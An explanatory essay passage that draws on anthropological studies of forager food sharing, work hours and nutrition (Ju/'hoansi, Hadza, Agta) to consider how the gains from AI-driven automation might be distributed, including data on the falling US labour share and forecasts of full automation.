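# What sharing in small foraging societies suggests about distributing the gains from automation

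## Why look at small foraging societies to think about an automated economy?

Foragers, or hunter-gatherers, live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. Everyone lived this way for most of the human past, and a few peoples still did, wholly or in part, when anthropologists began living with them and measuring their food and work in the twentieth century. In several of these societies, the anthropologists saw people share food with the whole camp, including those who had brought in little, and mock anyone who acted superior. Nobody paid wages, and no state enforced the sharing.

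Some writers have gone back to these records to ask what would entitle people to a share of what machines produce if machines did most of the work, and who would enforce that entitlement. Today most adults are entitled to a share through their jobs, and contract law and the freedom to quit or strike help them enforce it. Foragers established and enforced shares differently. Some of their methods may work only in a camp of thirty people who all know one another, but others may work outside such a camp.

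### Wages and the labour share

The labour share is the part of a country's income paid for human work. The rest goes mainly to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, land and shares in companies. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast about artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all the mental work people do), Dwarkesh Patel and the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell use the usual rule of thumb that about 60% of income has long gone to workers and most of the rest to owners. Wages also support many people who do not earn them. Parents feed children out of their pay, and taxes on pay fund much of what governments give to the old and the sick.

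The total wage bill equals the labour share multiplied by national income, so a falling labour share makes workers poorer only if it falls by a larger factor than income rises. Suppose income per person is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so wages are 60 and owners receive 40. If automation doubles income to 200 but cuts the labour share to 20%, wages fall to 40 while owners' income rises to 160. At that share, income would have to triple to keep wages at 60. If the labour share fell only to 50%, doubling income would raise wages to 100.

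The limiting case is full automation, in which machines can do every economically valuable task more cheaply than people. A person could still offer to work, but for no more than the machine costs, which might not be enough to buy food. Workers would also have less bargaining power, because an employer with machines that do the same job can wait out a strike.

Earlier automation did not end this way, which is a fair reason for doubt. *What remains scarce after AGI* calls it surprising that labour's share of income was still about 60% after the Industrial Revolution and all the machinery since. The usual explanation is that machines took over some tasks and made the remaining human tasks more valuable, but full automation would leave no human tasks.

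In the United States the labour share has nonetheless been falling. It stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to drop in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 52.8%, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The drop since 2010 is modest, with the share mostly staying near 54% to 57%, as Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income earned nationally, stood at 49.6% in the third quarter. If that holds, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street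 Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Economists disagree about how much of this decline came from automation, weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). Barr dates its start to 2001, about two decades before the current generation of AI arrived, so that AI cannot have started it.

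### Where automation stands in late 2026

AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Research is less automated. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and did none of it fully autonomously.

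The wider economy has changed little by comparison. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, judged the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3% through extra spending, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has so far had small effects on productivity and jobs, and noted that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

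Forecasters who look at the same facts differ by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a discussion that Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2027. These are different milestones, but both speakers also estimated the chance that an explosive improvement before 2029 would yield AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They differ because they disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI research can keep speeding it up without much more computing power. Under either forecast, people would still have to decide who gets paid, but under Kokotajlo's they would have very little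 time to do so.

### Foragers and their two kinds of economy

The foragers in most of these studies live in bands, which are camps of a few dozen people, usually several families tied by kinship or friendship. A band moves when food nearby runs low, and its membership changes through the year as families switch camps. Because they travel on foot, people own roughly what they can carry.

Not all foragers live like this. In the early 1980s the anthropologist James Woodburn, who had worked among the Hadza of Tanzania, sorted foraging societies by how long people wait between working and consuming. In an immediate-return society, people get food soon after they work for it, eat it quickly, store little wealth and put little weight on property rights. Woodburn placed the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi in this group. In a delayed-return society, people work for later returns from assets they can own,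 such as boats, fish weirs or stores of dried food, and the owners' rights matter a great deal. The salmon-fishing peoples of the northwest coast of North America, who preserved fish for the winter, are an example. The match between delay and property rights is loose, since some peoples emphasise property rights without waiting long for the yield.

An automated economy is a very large delayed-return economy. Someone has to build the data centres and power stations before they produce anything, and someone owns them. Furman puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year. But the foragers most admired for their sharing come from immediate-return societies, where there is almost nothing like this to own, so any lesson from them has to account for that difference.

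Four peoples come up often in research on sharing. The Ju/'hoansi live in the Kalahari Desert, on both sides of the Namibia-Botswana border. Older ethnographers called them the !Kung, and outsiders often group them with their neighbours as San or Bushmen. The Hadza live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. The Agta fish and hunt in the mountains and along the coast of northeastern Luzon, in the Philippines, and trade with rice farmers. The Ache hunted in the forests of eastern Paraguay until the 1970s, when most of them moved to permanent settlements.

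All four are modern peoples with histories of their own. In *How Hunter-Gatherers May Hold the Key to our Economic Future*, the anthropologist James Suzman describes Canaan, a squatter settlement outside the Namibian cattle town of Gobabis. Around 4,000 people live there, more than half of them Ju/'hoansi. About a century ago, white farmers and colonial police seized their ancestors' land. The farmers captured Ju/'hoansi for labour, beat them regularly and held their children hostage. When Namibia became independent in 1990, the new government demanded proper pay and housing for farm workers. By then better technology had made the farms less dependent on labour, so the farmers cut their workforces to the minimum, and many Ju/'hoansi had nowhere to go but places like Canaan. Some of the world's best-known foragers have already lost their work partly to machines, and they had no share in the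 land or the equipment when it happened.

Elsewhere, Suzman describes the Ju/'hoansi as largely isolated since the dawn of the species, in a *Financial Times* passage reposted in Belshaw's *Doomed to live in a Sisyphean purgatory*. That is hard to reconcile with the story of the farms. *Making a Living*, The Nation's review of Suzman's book *Work*, gives a better account of foragers in general, in which farmers, empires and later states drove most of them off their homelands onto poorer ground, and travellers then mistook the refugees' hardship for the ancient human condition. Twentieth-century fieldwork can show that a group kept up a practice under known circumstances, but it is much weaker evidence of how everyone lived 50,000 years ago.

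### Keynes's prediction and Suzman's argument

The modern interest in foragers as a guide to life after automation owes a lot to the economist John Maynard Keynes, although he never wrote about them in this connection. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", published in 1930 during the Great Depression, he predicted that within a century technology and investment would make rich countries so productive that people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week.

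Keynes based the prediction on a distinction between absolute needs and relative wants. Absolute needs, such as clean water and a home, have a limit, so enough production can meet them. Relative wants are for things that set a person above others. Production cannot satisfy these, because expensive shoes stop marking status once everybody has a pair. Economists now call such things positional goods. Keynes expected most people to turn to other pursuits once everyone's absolute needs were met, though he thought the habit of striving would be hard to lose.

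Output has grown about as Keynes hoped. According to Suzman, productivity gains alone should have cut the working week to eleven hours, yet many people work as long as before. Part of the reason may be how people receive income. Keynes proposed sharing the remaining work among everyone, which still assumes that employers need a little work from each person. In later work, as the reviewer in The Nation reads it, Keynes expected private investment to weaken long before society had met all its needs. Many people would then have too little work while others had too much, and Keynes looked to public investment to make up the shortfall.

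Suzman's argument starts from studies in the 1960s, which found that the Ju/'hoansi fed themselves on about 15 to 17 hours of work a week, a count that later researchers have disputed. Suzman argues that this was possible because they trusted that they could find food in the desert and worked only to meet short-term needs, while constant pressure to share got food to whoever lacked it. If people lived like that for much of the human past, unlimited wants and endless work are not built into human nature. Suzman traces them to farming, which made food depend on labour and exposed people to crop failure. Because machines now supply most of the energy that agricultural work once took from human bodies, rich societies could drop the habits that came with farming. Quartz's *What the Kalahari Bushmen can teach us*, a shorter version of the argument, applies it to jobs lost to AI and robots.

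One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people everywhere always want more, and the Ju/'hoansi may well be one. The argument is much less complete as advice, as Suzman partly concedes. Suzman writes that the older residents of Canaan would point out that having few wants was never enough, because the old life also required a society that cared little for wealth and in which everyone actively enforced equality. In the shorter version of the argument, dealing with inequality becomes a precondition for the rest, including leisure. That leaves open how anyone would enforce equality on the owners of a data centre.

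The reviewer in The Nation focuses on this point. The foragers in Suzman's book kept equal partly by demand sharing, in which people who lack something ask for it or take it, and the holder is expected to give it up. The reviewer sees no chance that people in rich countries would accept such scrutiny of their possessions, or return to a nomadic life. Supplying billions of people with heat, electricity and transport also takes long-range planning, which immediate-return foragers do little of. Suzman also doesn't explain how the rich would come to give anything up. The reviewer also thought Suzman had exaggerated automation, citing estimates that only 14% of jobs would disappear in the coming decades. That criticism is weaker now, because the estimates predate the AI systems that now write most of Anthropic's code.

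### Mechanism and condition

Suzman finds the forager way of life instructive and the reviewer finds it out of reach, but both treat it as a package. Its practices may depend on quite different conditions, so it is more useful to compare them one at a time. For each practice, we can identify the mechanism, meaning what people do and how it gets food or income to someone who would otherwise go without, and the condition that makes it work. We can then ask whether that condition would hold in an economy where machines do most of the work and most people are strangers.

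Foragers who walk from camp to camp own little because they have to carry whatever they keep, and people who own little have less to be unequal about. That limit doesn't apply to someone with a house or a bank account, and praising the simple life will not bring it back.

A camp member's claim to food works because everyone in the camp knows who belongs there. The people of a country cannot all know each other, but governments already keep registers of citizens and residents, which could show who is entitled to a cash payment. The people who control the machines would also have to honour that claim, which is harder to achieve.

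## Did foraging peoples live in abundance?

Suzman's case for shorter hours assumes that foragers had enough and stopped working once they did. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins made that idea famous at a 1966 conference on hunting peoples, where he called foragers the original affluent society. Most textbooks of the time described them as working constantly just to stay alive.

In the full version of his argument, *The Original Affluent Society* (1972), Sahlins called a society affluent when its people could easily satisfy all their material wants, either by producing much or by desiring little. Economists usually assume that wants are almost unlimited, so only rising output can narrow the gap between wants and means. Sahlins argued that foragers took a "Zen road" instead. They wanted few things and could supply them with simple tools. He granted that this left them with an objectively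 low standard of living.

On this account, foragers wanted little because they had to keep moving. Richard Lee's *The Dobe Ju hoansi* (2016) describes a Ju/'hoan camp in a forest of mongongo trees, whose nuts were the staple food. The camp would use up the nuts within 1.5 kilometres in the first week, within 3 kilometres in the second and within 5 in the third. Each extra week meant a longer walk, so people moved on. A store of food would have kept them near ground they had already picked over. Sahlins acknowledged that many foraging peoples killed some infants and old people, which he attributed more to the difficulty of carrying them than of feeding them. He also set aside the salmon-fishing peoples of the northwest coast, whose comparative wealth nobody disputed.

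### Hours of work

Sahlins relied mainly on two field studies. In 1948 McCarthy and McArthur recorded how small groups of Aboriginal Australians got their food at two camps in Arnhem Land, in the far north. They spent 14 days at Fish Creek and seven at Hemple Bay. Adults spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food, in bursts, and slept a good deal in the daytime. One man at Fish Creek never went hunting with the others. He repaired spears, made pipes and spent most of his time talking, eating and sleeping.

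The other study is Lee's, of a camp at Dobe in Botswana. For four weeks from 6 July 1964, Lee checked at sunrise and sunset what each person was doing that day, counted the people eating (31 on an average night) and weighed samples of the food. Adults went out for food on average 2.4 days a week, which Lee converts to about 20 hours and Sahlins, assuming a six-hour workday, to about 15. Sahlins added other cases, including Woodburn's rough guess of under two hours a day among the Hadza, and concluded that foragers typically spent three to five hours a day producing food.

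These figures do not all count the same things. The Arnhem Land hours include preparing food and Lee's do not, although cracking nuts alone took each person at Dobe about an hour a day. Lee later estimated the remaining work as well, in hours a week:

| Kind of work | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting food | 21.6 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Making and mending tools | 7.5 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Housework, including cooking | 15.4 | 22.4 | 18.9 |
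| Total | 44.5 | 40.1 | 42.3 |

Getting food was only two-fifths of the work. Counting only that part exaggerates how much less women worked than men, and including the other tasks halves the difference.

Lee still thinks the Ju/'hoansi had an easier life than wage earners, because the 40 hours counted for a job leave out housework too. He cites research from 1975 in which North American wage earners, especially those with many children, did up to 40 hours of housework on top of their jobs. Including housework for both groups is the right comparison, and the Ju/'hoansi still have the shorter week, though the contrast is no longer 15 hours against 40. Lee's list of tasks also omits childcare.

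In *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, David Kaplan (2000) gives other examples of how much the estimates depend on what counts as work. Hawkes and O'Connell's figure for the Alyawarra of central Australia, who lived in similar country with similar tools, was two to five times Lee's figure for the Ju/'hoansi because it included time spent processing food. Polly Wiessner, who also worked with the Ju/'hoansi, thought that adding the hours they spent on social relations could raise a 14-hour week to 40 hours. Kaplan sees no good reason to leave those hours out. An office worker counts lunch with a client as work, so a walk to another camp to keep up a tie with a relative might count too.

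Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, avoided much of this trouble by applying one broad definition of work to every society they studied. It included cooking, housework, childcare and learning as well as producing food and earning money. They used records that anthropologists had collected in eight small-scale societies between 1972 and 1987, with 45,019 observations of 863 adults. A researcher would visit a randomly chosen person or group at a random time of day and write down what they were doing. Someone who was working at 40 of 100 checks was estimated to have worked for about 40% of the period.

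Bhui and colleagues then found that men who did more of their work for the market also worked longer in total. Men with no commercial work worked about 45 hours a week, and a complete shift to commercial work was associated with about 55. Women worked about 53 or 54 hours whether or not they produced for the market. The pattern was much the same when the researchers added survey data from 14 industrialised countries. In many of the small societies, few people did mostly commercial work, so the 55-hour figure is based on limited data. The study also cannot show that markets caused the longer hours.

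Bhui and colleagues conclude that even the least commercial people generally worked harder than Sahlins claimed. That is true of small-scale societies in general, but it is weak evidence about foragers, because only one society in the comparison lives by foraging, the Efe of the Ituri Forest in what was then Zaire. The Mekranoti of Brazil and two Machiguenga communities in Peru combine foraging with gardening, and the rest are gardeners in Venezuela, herders in Kenya and farmers in Indonesia. The Efe sample has 43 people, and they worked the second least of all the societies compared. The 45 hours for men with no commercial work is almost exactly Lee's total for Ju/'hoan men. The figure for women is well above Lee's, perhaps partly because Bhui and colleagues counted childcare.

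Comparing one people with another also mixes up the effects of foraging with those of climate, neighbours and customs. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by comparing ten camps of a single people, the Agta. Four times a day, the researchers recorded what everyone in camp was doing, making 10,706 observations of 359 people, 142 of them adults. Adults spent 29% of daylight hours working outside camp, 24% on chores and 12% looking after children. The remaining 35% was leisure, about four hours of a twelve-hour day, and did not differ significantly between men and women.

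Some camps did only foraging when they worked outside camp, while in others up to 80% of that work was something else, mostly farm labour. Camps with more of this other work had less leisure. The fitted line implies that going from none to 80% would reduce an adult's leisure by a little under two hours a day, or about 15% of daylight hours. Most of the loss fell on women, and the smaller drop for men could be chance. Ten camps is a small number for a regression, but the effect on women is fairly strong and held after controlling for age and having a small child.

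The Agta result supports Sahlins's idea that foraging leaves more free time than small-scale farming. But the Agta sold or traded about half of the meat and fish they caught, by weight, so they were not living on wild food alone. A kilogram of meat bought about 1.4 kilograms of rice, with roughly two and a half times the calories of the meat. Few Agta owned the rice fields, so when they farmed, they mostly worked for others.

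### Hunger and early death

Sahlins's claim depends on people having enough food as well as short hours, and Lee thought they did. The food recorded in his diary came to 2,355 calories and 96 grams of protein per person per day. He and the demographer Nancy Howell later weighed 201 people in July, October and January to see whether the dry season hurt them. Adults lost between 0.7% and 2.3% of their weight from October to January, depending on the place, while losses of 6% or more were not unusual elsewhere in Africa.

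Kaplan begins his reply by questioning the quality of the evidence. The Fish Creek camp consisted of nine adults whom the researchers had picked up at a mission station and persuaded to take part. They had no children to feed and were used to eating flour and sugar. On the fifth day several of the men, tired of wild food, walked to a settlement to buy flour and rice, and apparently had to be talked out of eating it. Sahlins himself had serious reservations about these data and asked readers to treat them as an experiment. The Dobe diary covers a single month. Lee describes that July as neither the best nor the worst time of year, but a few pages later as a time of relative plenty. In his doctoral thesis he had written that life in the three lean months came close to the precarious existence once associated with hunting and gathering.

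The more serious objection is that the Ju/'hoansi may have been underfed. Howell, who lived with them for two years, agreed that they had a great deal of leisure even in the worst season, but she also found them very thin, heard them complain of hunger at all times of the year, and thought hunger probably contributed to many deaths from infection. The medical researchers Truswell and Hansen suspected that a chronic or seasonal lack of calories helped explain why the Ju/'hoansi were short. Lee came to accept that undernutrition in childhood might be part of the reason, since children who grew up on milk and grain at cattle posts became taller. *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"* (2011), a re-analysis of data from the 1960s, concludes that their nutrition and health were precarious at best and, at worst, typical of a society in danger of extinction.

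Some of the free time was a result of food shortage. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of the mongongo crop in the area where Wiessner was working, and heavy rain scattered the game. By August people had stopped looking for food because, they said, there was nothing worth hunting or gathering. They sat in camp, talked and mended tools, and an observer would have recorded most of that time as leisure. The millions of nuts that Sahlins said rotted on the ground each year aren't good evidence of abundance either. Melvin Konner, another anthropologist who worked with the Ju/'hoansi, imagined a woman who has eaten little but nuts for a week and goes hungry for a day rather than walk ten miles in the heat, carrying a child, to fetch more. Deciding that the nuts aren't worth the effort does not make her affluent.

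This also weakens the claim about wants. Sahlins had little direct evidence of what foragers wanted, and mostly inferred it from the fact that they could have worked more and did not. But people who want a lot will also stop working when another hour brings in almost nothing. Foragers who gained access to shops and money often turned out to want many things.

Konner estimated Ju/'hoan childhood mortality at 50% and life expectancy at birth at about 30 years, and found it strange to call such a society affluent. His objection seems right, at least if affluence covers more than working hours.

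### What Sahlins's defenders can still say

Many people can live well past 30 in a society where life expectancy is 30. If half of all children die at an average age of 2, the other half must live to 58 on average for the mean to be 30. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, studied death rates in foraging and gardening societies around the world and argued that the human body is adapted to last about 68 to 78 years. (Hillard Kaplan is not the David Kaplan who criticised Sahlins.) Long life after the childbearing years is therefore not due to modern medicine alone. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers*, however, reports comparatively high death rates and much violence among the Hiwi of Venezuela, and suggests that they may resemble ancient foragers more closely than the better-known peoples do.

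Defenders can also compare foragers with other societies. Sahlins pointed out that simple farmers and herders went hungry too, and that most surviving foragers were living on poor land. In *Hunter-gatherers have less famine than agriculturalists*, Berbesque, Marlowe and colleagues (2014) used a large cross-cultural database to compare how much famine societies had. After allowing for habitat quality, they found that foragers had significantly less than other societies. One likely reason is that foragers ate a wider variety of foods, while a farming village that depends on a few crops can lose nearly everything to one disease or drought. *Famine Foods*, a review of what people eat in crises, draws the same contrast. *The future of human malnutrition*, another review, dates a new burden of undernutrition to the beginnings of agriculture and adds that earlier foragers could grow fairly large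 on their mixed diets. None of this contradicts Howell, because people can be thin and hungry every dry season and still seldom suffer a famine.

"Abundance" has to mean something modest here. Some foragers met a short list of wants with simple tools and had several free hours on most days, probably more than the small farmers around them. They also faced repeated shortages, and many of their children died. Kaplan quotes the economic anthropologist Elizabeth Cashdan, who calls the original thesis an overstatement but still thinks that many foragers had plenty of leisure and ate very well. The evidence for leisure is good, but her claim about food looks too generous, at least for the Ju/'hoansi.

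### Shortage, luck and high output

Lee's July diary shows how uneven the supply of meat was. Seven men spent 78 man-days hunting and made 18 kills, about one for every four days of effort. One man, Toma, killed four warthogs with the help of his two excellent dogs, and these provided two-thirds of the meat. Had each hunter kept his own catch, most families would have had little or no meat that month. Instead, the camp shared the meat, which averaged about nine ounces per person per day. Lee says that if he had to name a single feature that makes this way of life possible, it would be sharing. He adds that people often grumble about sharing, and that they do it because it works for them.

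The sharing that later writers admire was thus a way of coping with food that was scarce and arrived irregularly. Machines that could do every job might instead produce far more than people need, and their output would not depend on whether a particular hunter found a warthog. The owners could then feed everyone with a tiny part of what they had, whereas a Ju/'hoan hunter gave away most of his meat. But the hunter came home with nothing on most days and ate what others brought in, so he had a self-interested reason to share that the owner of a data centre would not have.

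## Why do foragers share food?

For decades, many anthropologists thought foragers share mainly because a hunter needs other men's meat on his unlucky days. This explanation assumes that the hunter owns the animal, chooses who gets it and can count on those people to share with him later. Researchers who have worked with the Hadza disagree about all three assumptions.

### One kill, from hunter to hearths

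Hadza men hunt with bows and arrows, usually alone. A man who has hit a large animal often goes back to camp for help in tracking it, the anthropologist Frank Marlowe writes in *Better to Receive Than to Give*. Woodburn, who began fieldwork among the Hadza in the late 1950s, described how men, women and children walk out to the carcass to carry the meat and divide some of it on the spot. Back in camp, they divide it again with those who stayed behind, perhaps 25 or 30 people in all. Whenever one household runs out, its members put gentle pressure on anyone who still has meat, and the sharing starts again.

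Woodburn called this "the people's meat". Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (2014), in *More Lessons from the Hadza about Men's Work*, took the same view after observing nine Hadza camps for 256 days in the 1980s. They had the definite impression that nobody regarded the hunter as the owner and that he did not control who got what. People demanded "Where's mine?", often insistently, but not as if they were collecting a debt. A few rules apply to particular parts. Only grown men are supposed to eat the neck, heart and liver of a large animal, and the hunter's household usually gets the skin of an impala.

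Hawkes and her colleagues also weighed the meat that reached each household from 20 large carcasses. When the animal weighed less than 180 kg, the hunter's household got 2.3 kg on average and other men's households got 2.5 kg. When it was bigger, the hunter's household averaged 29.9 kg and other men's households averaged 16.7 kg. Even then, the hunter's family got only about a tenth of the animal's live weight.

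Marlowe and another anthropologist, Brian Wood, found a larger hunter's share in camps they studied between 2005 and 2009. The hunter's household held 42% of the meat after the first division in camp but ate only about 18%, because neighbours and visitors then came for their shares. Hawkes and colleagues think much of the gap between the two teams' figures comes from how the meat was counted. Wood and Marlowe included skins and left out meat that people ate at the kill or took elsewhere. When Hawkes and her colleagues recalculated their own figures as a share of the meat reaching hunters' households, the successful hunter's portion rose to 25%, against 15.5% for each of the others. Both teams agree that a hunter's family gets more than any other family, and that most of the meat goes to other people.

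The Haiǁom, a San people of northern Namibia, also share meat in waves, as Widlok (2023) describes in *Hide and Seek a Share*. The people who took part in the kill get meat first. Back in camp, the next shares go to those who provided the hunter's arrows or told him where the animals were. Once the meat is cooked, anyone who is around and hungry gets some, even if they had nothing to do with the hunt. Anyone who receives meat then has to share it with the next person who has none.

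Other foods are shared much less widely. Woodburn wrote that a Hadza man alone will cook and eat a small animal where he killed it, and that men gather plant food for themselves and normally bring none back. Women bring home tubers and berries almost every day. They give a considerable amount to other households, but they keep more of it for their own household and close relatives than men keep of their meat. Men can sometimes hide honey and take it straight to their families. According to Widlok's *Sharing* (2021), foragers elsewhere also keep small items more readily than large animals, and share food from the land more readily than food from a shop. The Mbendjele of central Africa are happy to share most personal possessions, but they sell songs and rituals.

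### Asking and hiding

The anthropologist Nicolas Peterson introduced the term "demand sharing" in 1993 for a pattern he knew from Aboriginal Australia, in which the person who lacks something starts the transfer. Woodburn observed the same pattern among the Hadza, who considered it wrong to refuse someone who asked for meat. He also insisted that such sharing is not a form of exchange. A gift puts the receiver under an obligation to the giver, so a generous giver can gain followers. Someone who receives a share after asking for it owes nothing, so the giver gains no such power.

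People do not always ask out loud. Among the Haiǁom, a person can request tobacco or a turn on the pipe by coming to a fireplace and holding out an open hand. Children learn how to ask. In the introduction to *Towards a Broader View of Hunter-Gatherer Sharing*, Lavi and Friesem (2019) describe a film of a two-year-old Aboriginal child who wants some of the fish his aunt is grilling. She tells him to say that he does not have a fish instead of saying that he wants one. He rephrases the request and she gives him a piece at once.

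Polly Wiessner reports, however, that most sharing among the Ju/'hoansi happens without any demand. People might give without being asked because they know a request would follow, and an observer who counted only spoken requests would miss that. Woodburn's "gentle pressures" sound milder than what Hawkes and her colleagues heard in Hadza camps two decades later. Bram Tucker reports in Lavi and Friesem's volume that the Mikea of Madagascar rarely share food at all.

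People hide things because it is hard to refuse a request for something in plain sight. Widlok, who usually brings tobacco when he visits the Haiǁom, watched a man named Tsab put most of his portion into a snuff tin and some into a small pouch. When neighbours asked for tobacco, Tsab brought out the pouch and gave each of them a smaller pinch than the last. Other researchers have seen people keep two pouches in the same way. Jimmy, a Pintupi man in Australia, taught the anthropologist Fred Myers to hide some of his things for the same reason. But when Jimmy learned that Myers had given away all his cigarettes, he gave Myers some of his own.

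Widlok argues that hiding shows how strongly people are expected to share, because nobody would need a second pouch if they could say no. That seems right about what Tsab could openly refuse his neighbours. But hiding also limits what sharing can redistribute, since people can't ask for what they don't know about. Money caused so much trouble when it reached these camps partly because a coin is easy to hide, while a dead zebra is impossible to hide.

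### What a large kill is worth

If a hunter brings home 100 kg of meat and his family can eat only 10 kg before the rest spoils, they lose almost nothing by giving away the other 90 kg. A neighbour who has had no meat for a week benefits greatly from the first few kilograms.

This explains why people lose little by sharing a large animal and much more by sharing a handful of berries. But the figure of 10 kg depends on the neighbours as well as on how fast meat rots. Hunters can dry meat, though Hawkes and her colleagues saw the Hadza do so at only one of their camps, where hunters had killed 30 large animals in 47 days and were drying meat to trade with farmers. Woodburn thought that drying and storing meat would normally be wasted effort, because other people would ask for it when their own ran out.

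A hunter loses little by giving away surplus food, but that does not determine who should get it or explain why he would spend his days hunting an animal he will mostly give away. Anthropologists have proposed several explanations, and each implies a different division of the food.

Kinship is the most familiar explanation for food sharing. People feed their relatives, and evolution would favour this because relatives share many of the same genes. If kinship explained forager sharing, hunters would choose prey that fed their own households best, and close relatives would get the largest shares.

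If reciprocity explained food sharing, a hunter would give meat to people who had given him some or would do so later. The important prediction is contingency, meaning that what a household receives depends on what it has given. The shares of a man who never repaid would shrink.

Risk pooling means sharing good and bad luck across households so that fewer go without. If each hunter succeeds on 28% of days, a family that relies on one hunter has no fresh meat on the other 72%. If ten hunters share their meat and their luck is independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.72^10, or about 4%. Sharing doesn't increase the number of animals each hunter kills, but the camp almost always has meat. If this is why people share, we would expect them to share foods with the most erratic supply most widely and to give to whoever is short.

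The success rate in that example is a little above the 23% Lee's seven hunters achieved at Dobe in July 1964, and far above the Hadza rate for large animals. Hawkes and her colleagues counted 71 large animals in 2,072 hunter-days, a success rate of 3.4% a day. At that rate, ten independent hunters would all fail on 71% of days. But a large animal feeds a camp for longer than a day, so a week is a fairer unit. A lone hunter would get nothing in 78% of weeks, while ten hunters would all get nothing in about 9%.

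Pooling food helps much less when everyone has bad luck at once. In the wet and early dry seasons, the hunters Wood and Marlowe studied killed a large animal on only 0.4% of hunting days, and one camp killed none in 340 hunting days. Sharing meat within the camp could not help those families, who presumably relied on plant foods, honey and small animals.

Researchers often combine risk pooling and reciprocity under the name "risk-reduction reciprocity", but people could pool risk without keeping accounts. They would only need a rule that those who have food feed those who don't. A free rider, someone who is able to contribute but adds little or nothing, could exploit this rule by taking from the common supply.

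In tolerated scrounging, which the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones called "tolerated theft", a hunter who is full gives up meat when a hungry neighbour presses hard for it, because defending it would be more trouble than it is worth to him. Nobody has to keep track of debts or follow a sharing rule. If this explanation is right, people share food that comes in large packages with anyone who is present and hungry, and the hunter should not expect repayment.

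In *Why Hunt?*, Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella (2022) point out that Blurton Jones's account doesn't explain why a man would hunt a zebra, knowing that others will take most of it, when he could hunt something he can keep. Hawkes and her colleagues explain this by reputation. They argue that a man known for killing big animals becomes a valuable neighbour and ally and a dangerous rival, which makes up for the meat he loses. On this account, men should prefer the foods that most people will see and eat, even if their families would be better fed on something else.

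These explanations can be true together. The anthropologist Bruce Winterhalder reviewed several of them and concluded that sharing has more than one cause, and that its form varies with the circumstances. That is probably right, but it doesn't show which cause matters most in a Hadza camp.

### What Hadza hunters do

The main test of reciprocity used the weights from those 20 carcasses. If men were "storing meat in their neighbors' bellies", households that received meat from a man's kill should later have given him meat from their own. Hawkes and her colleagues reported in *Hadza meat sharing* (2001) that the shares did not fit this pattern.

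Another anthropologist, Michael Gurven, reanalysed the data in 2004 and found that the shares people received depended more on what they gave among the Hadza than in any other society he compared. Hawkes and her colleagues answered that this correlation could arise without any trading, for two reasons. The researchers had watched some men for many more days than others, and the men they watched for longer were more likely to be seen both giving and receiving. Good hunters also killed more often, so even if every household took an equal share of every carcass, two good hunters would receive meat from each other more often than two bad ones and would seem to be trading.

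The answer is convincing for the Hadza figures and removes their evidence for repayment, but 20 carcasses are too few to rule out that men repay over years or with something other than meat. The evidence for reciprocity is better elsewhere. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues list five peoples, including the Ache, among whom researchers found that how much people received clearly depended on their giving, though givers in these studies did not expect to get back as much as they gave.

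Bird, Smith and Kushnick (2002) tested predictions about risk pooling among the Meriam, who fish, collect shellfish and hunt turtles in the Torres Strait off northern Australia. The size of a harvest strongly predicted whether a household would share some of it. Tolerated scrounging would also lead people to share big harvests, so this result alone can't distinguish it from risk pooling. Two large cross-cultural analyses cited by Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues found that people share more beyond the household where their food supply is riskier. This is better evidence for pooling, but it doesn't show how people get those who have food to share it.

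Hawkes and her colleagues tested the kinship explanation by asking whether Hadza men could feed their own families better by hunting small animals, which they saw several times a day and mostly ignored. In 1990 the researchers gave men rations and a wage to catch as many small animals as they could. Over 28 days with a researcher along, the men pursued small animals 164 times and caught 12, or about 0.43 a day. On ordinary hunts, they caught small animals on 7% of days. They also caught 17 animals in snares over 14 days.

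From these figures the researchers worked out what a hunter's household would gain if he stopped for small animals. Hunting large game produced 0.78 kg of animal per hour, of which his household kept about 10%, or 0.078 kg. Chasing the least rewarding kind of small animal produced 0.23 kg per hour of pursuit, and they assumed that his household kept all of it. The household also got a tenth of whatever the other men killed. For a camp with six hunters, the amounts reaching one man's household, in kilograms per hour, are these:

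| | The other five ignore small animals | The other five pursue them |
|---|---|---|
| He ignores small animals | 0.468 | 0.078 |
| He pursues them | 0.620 | 0.230 |

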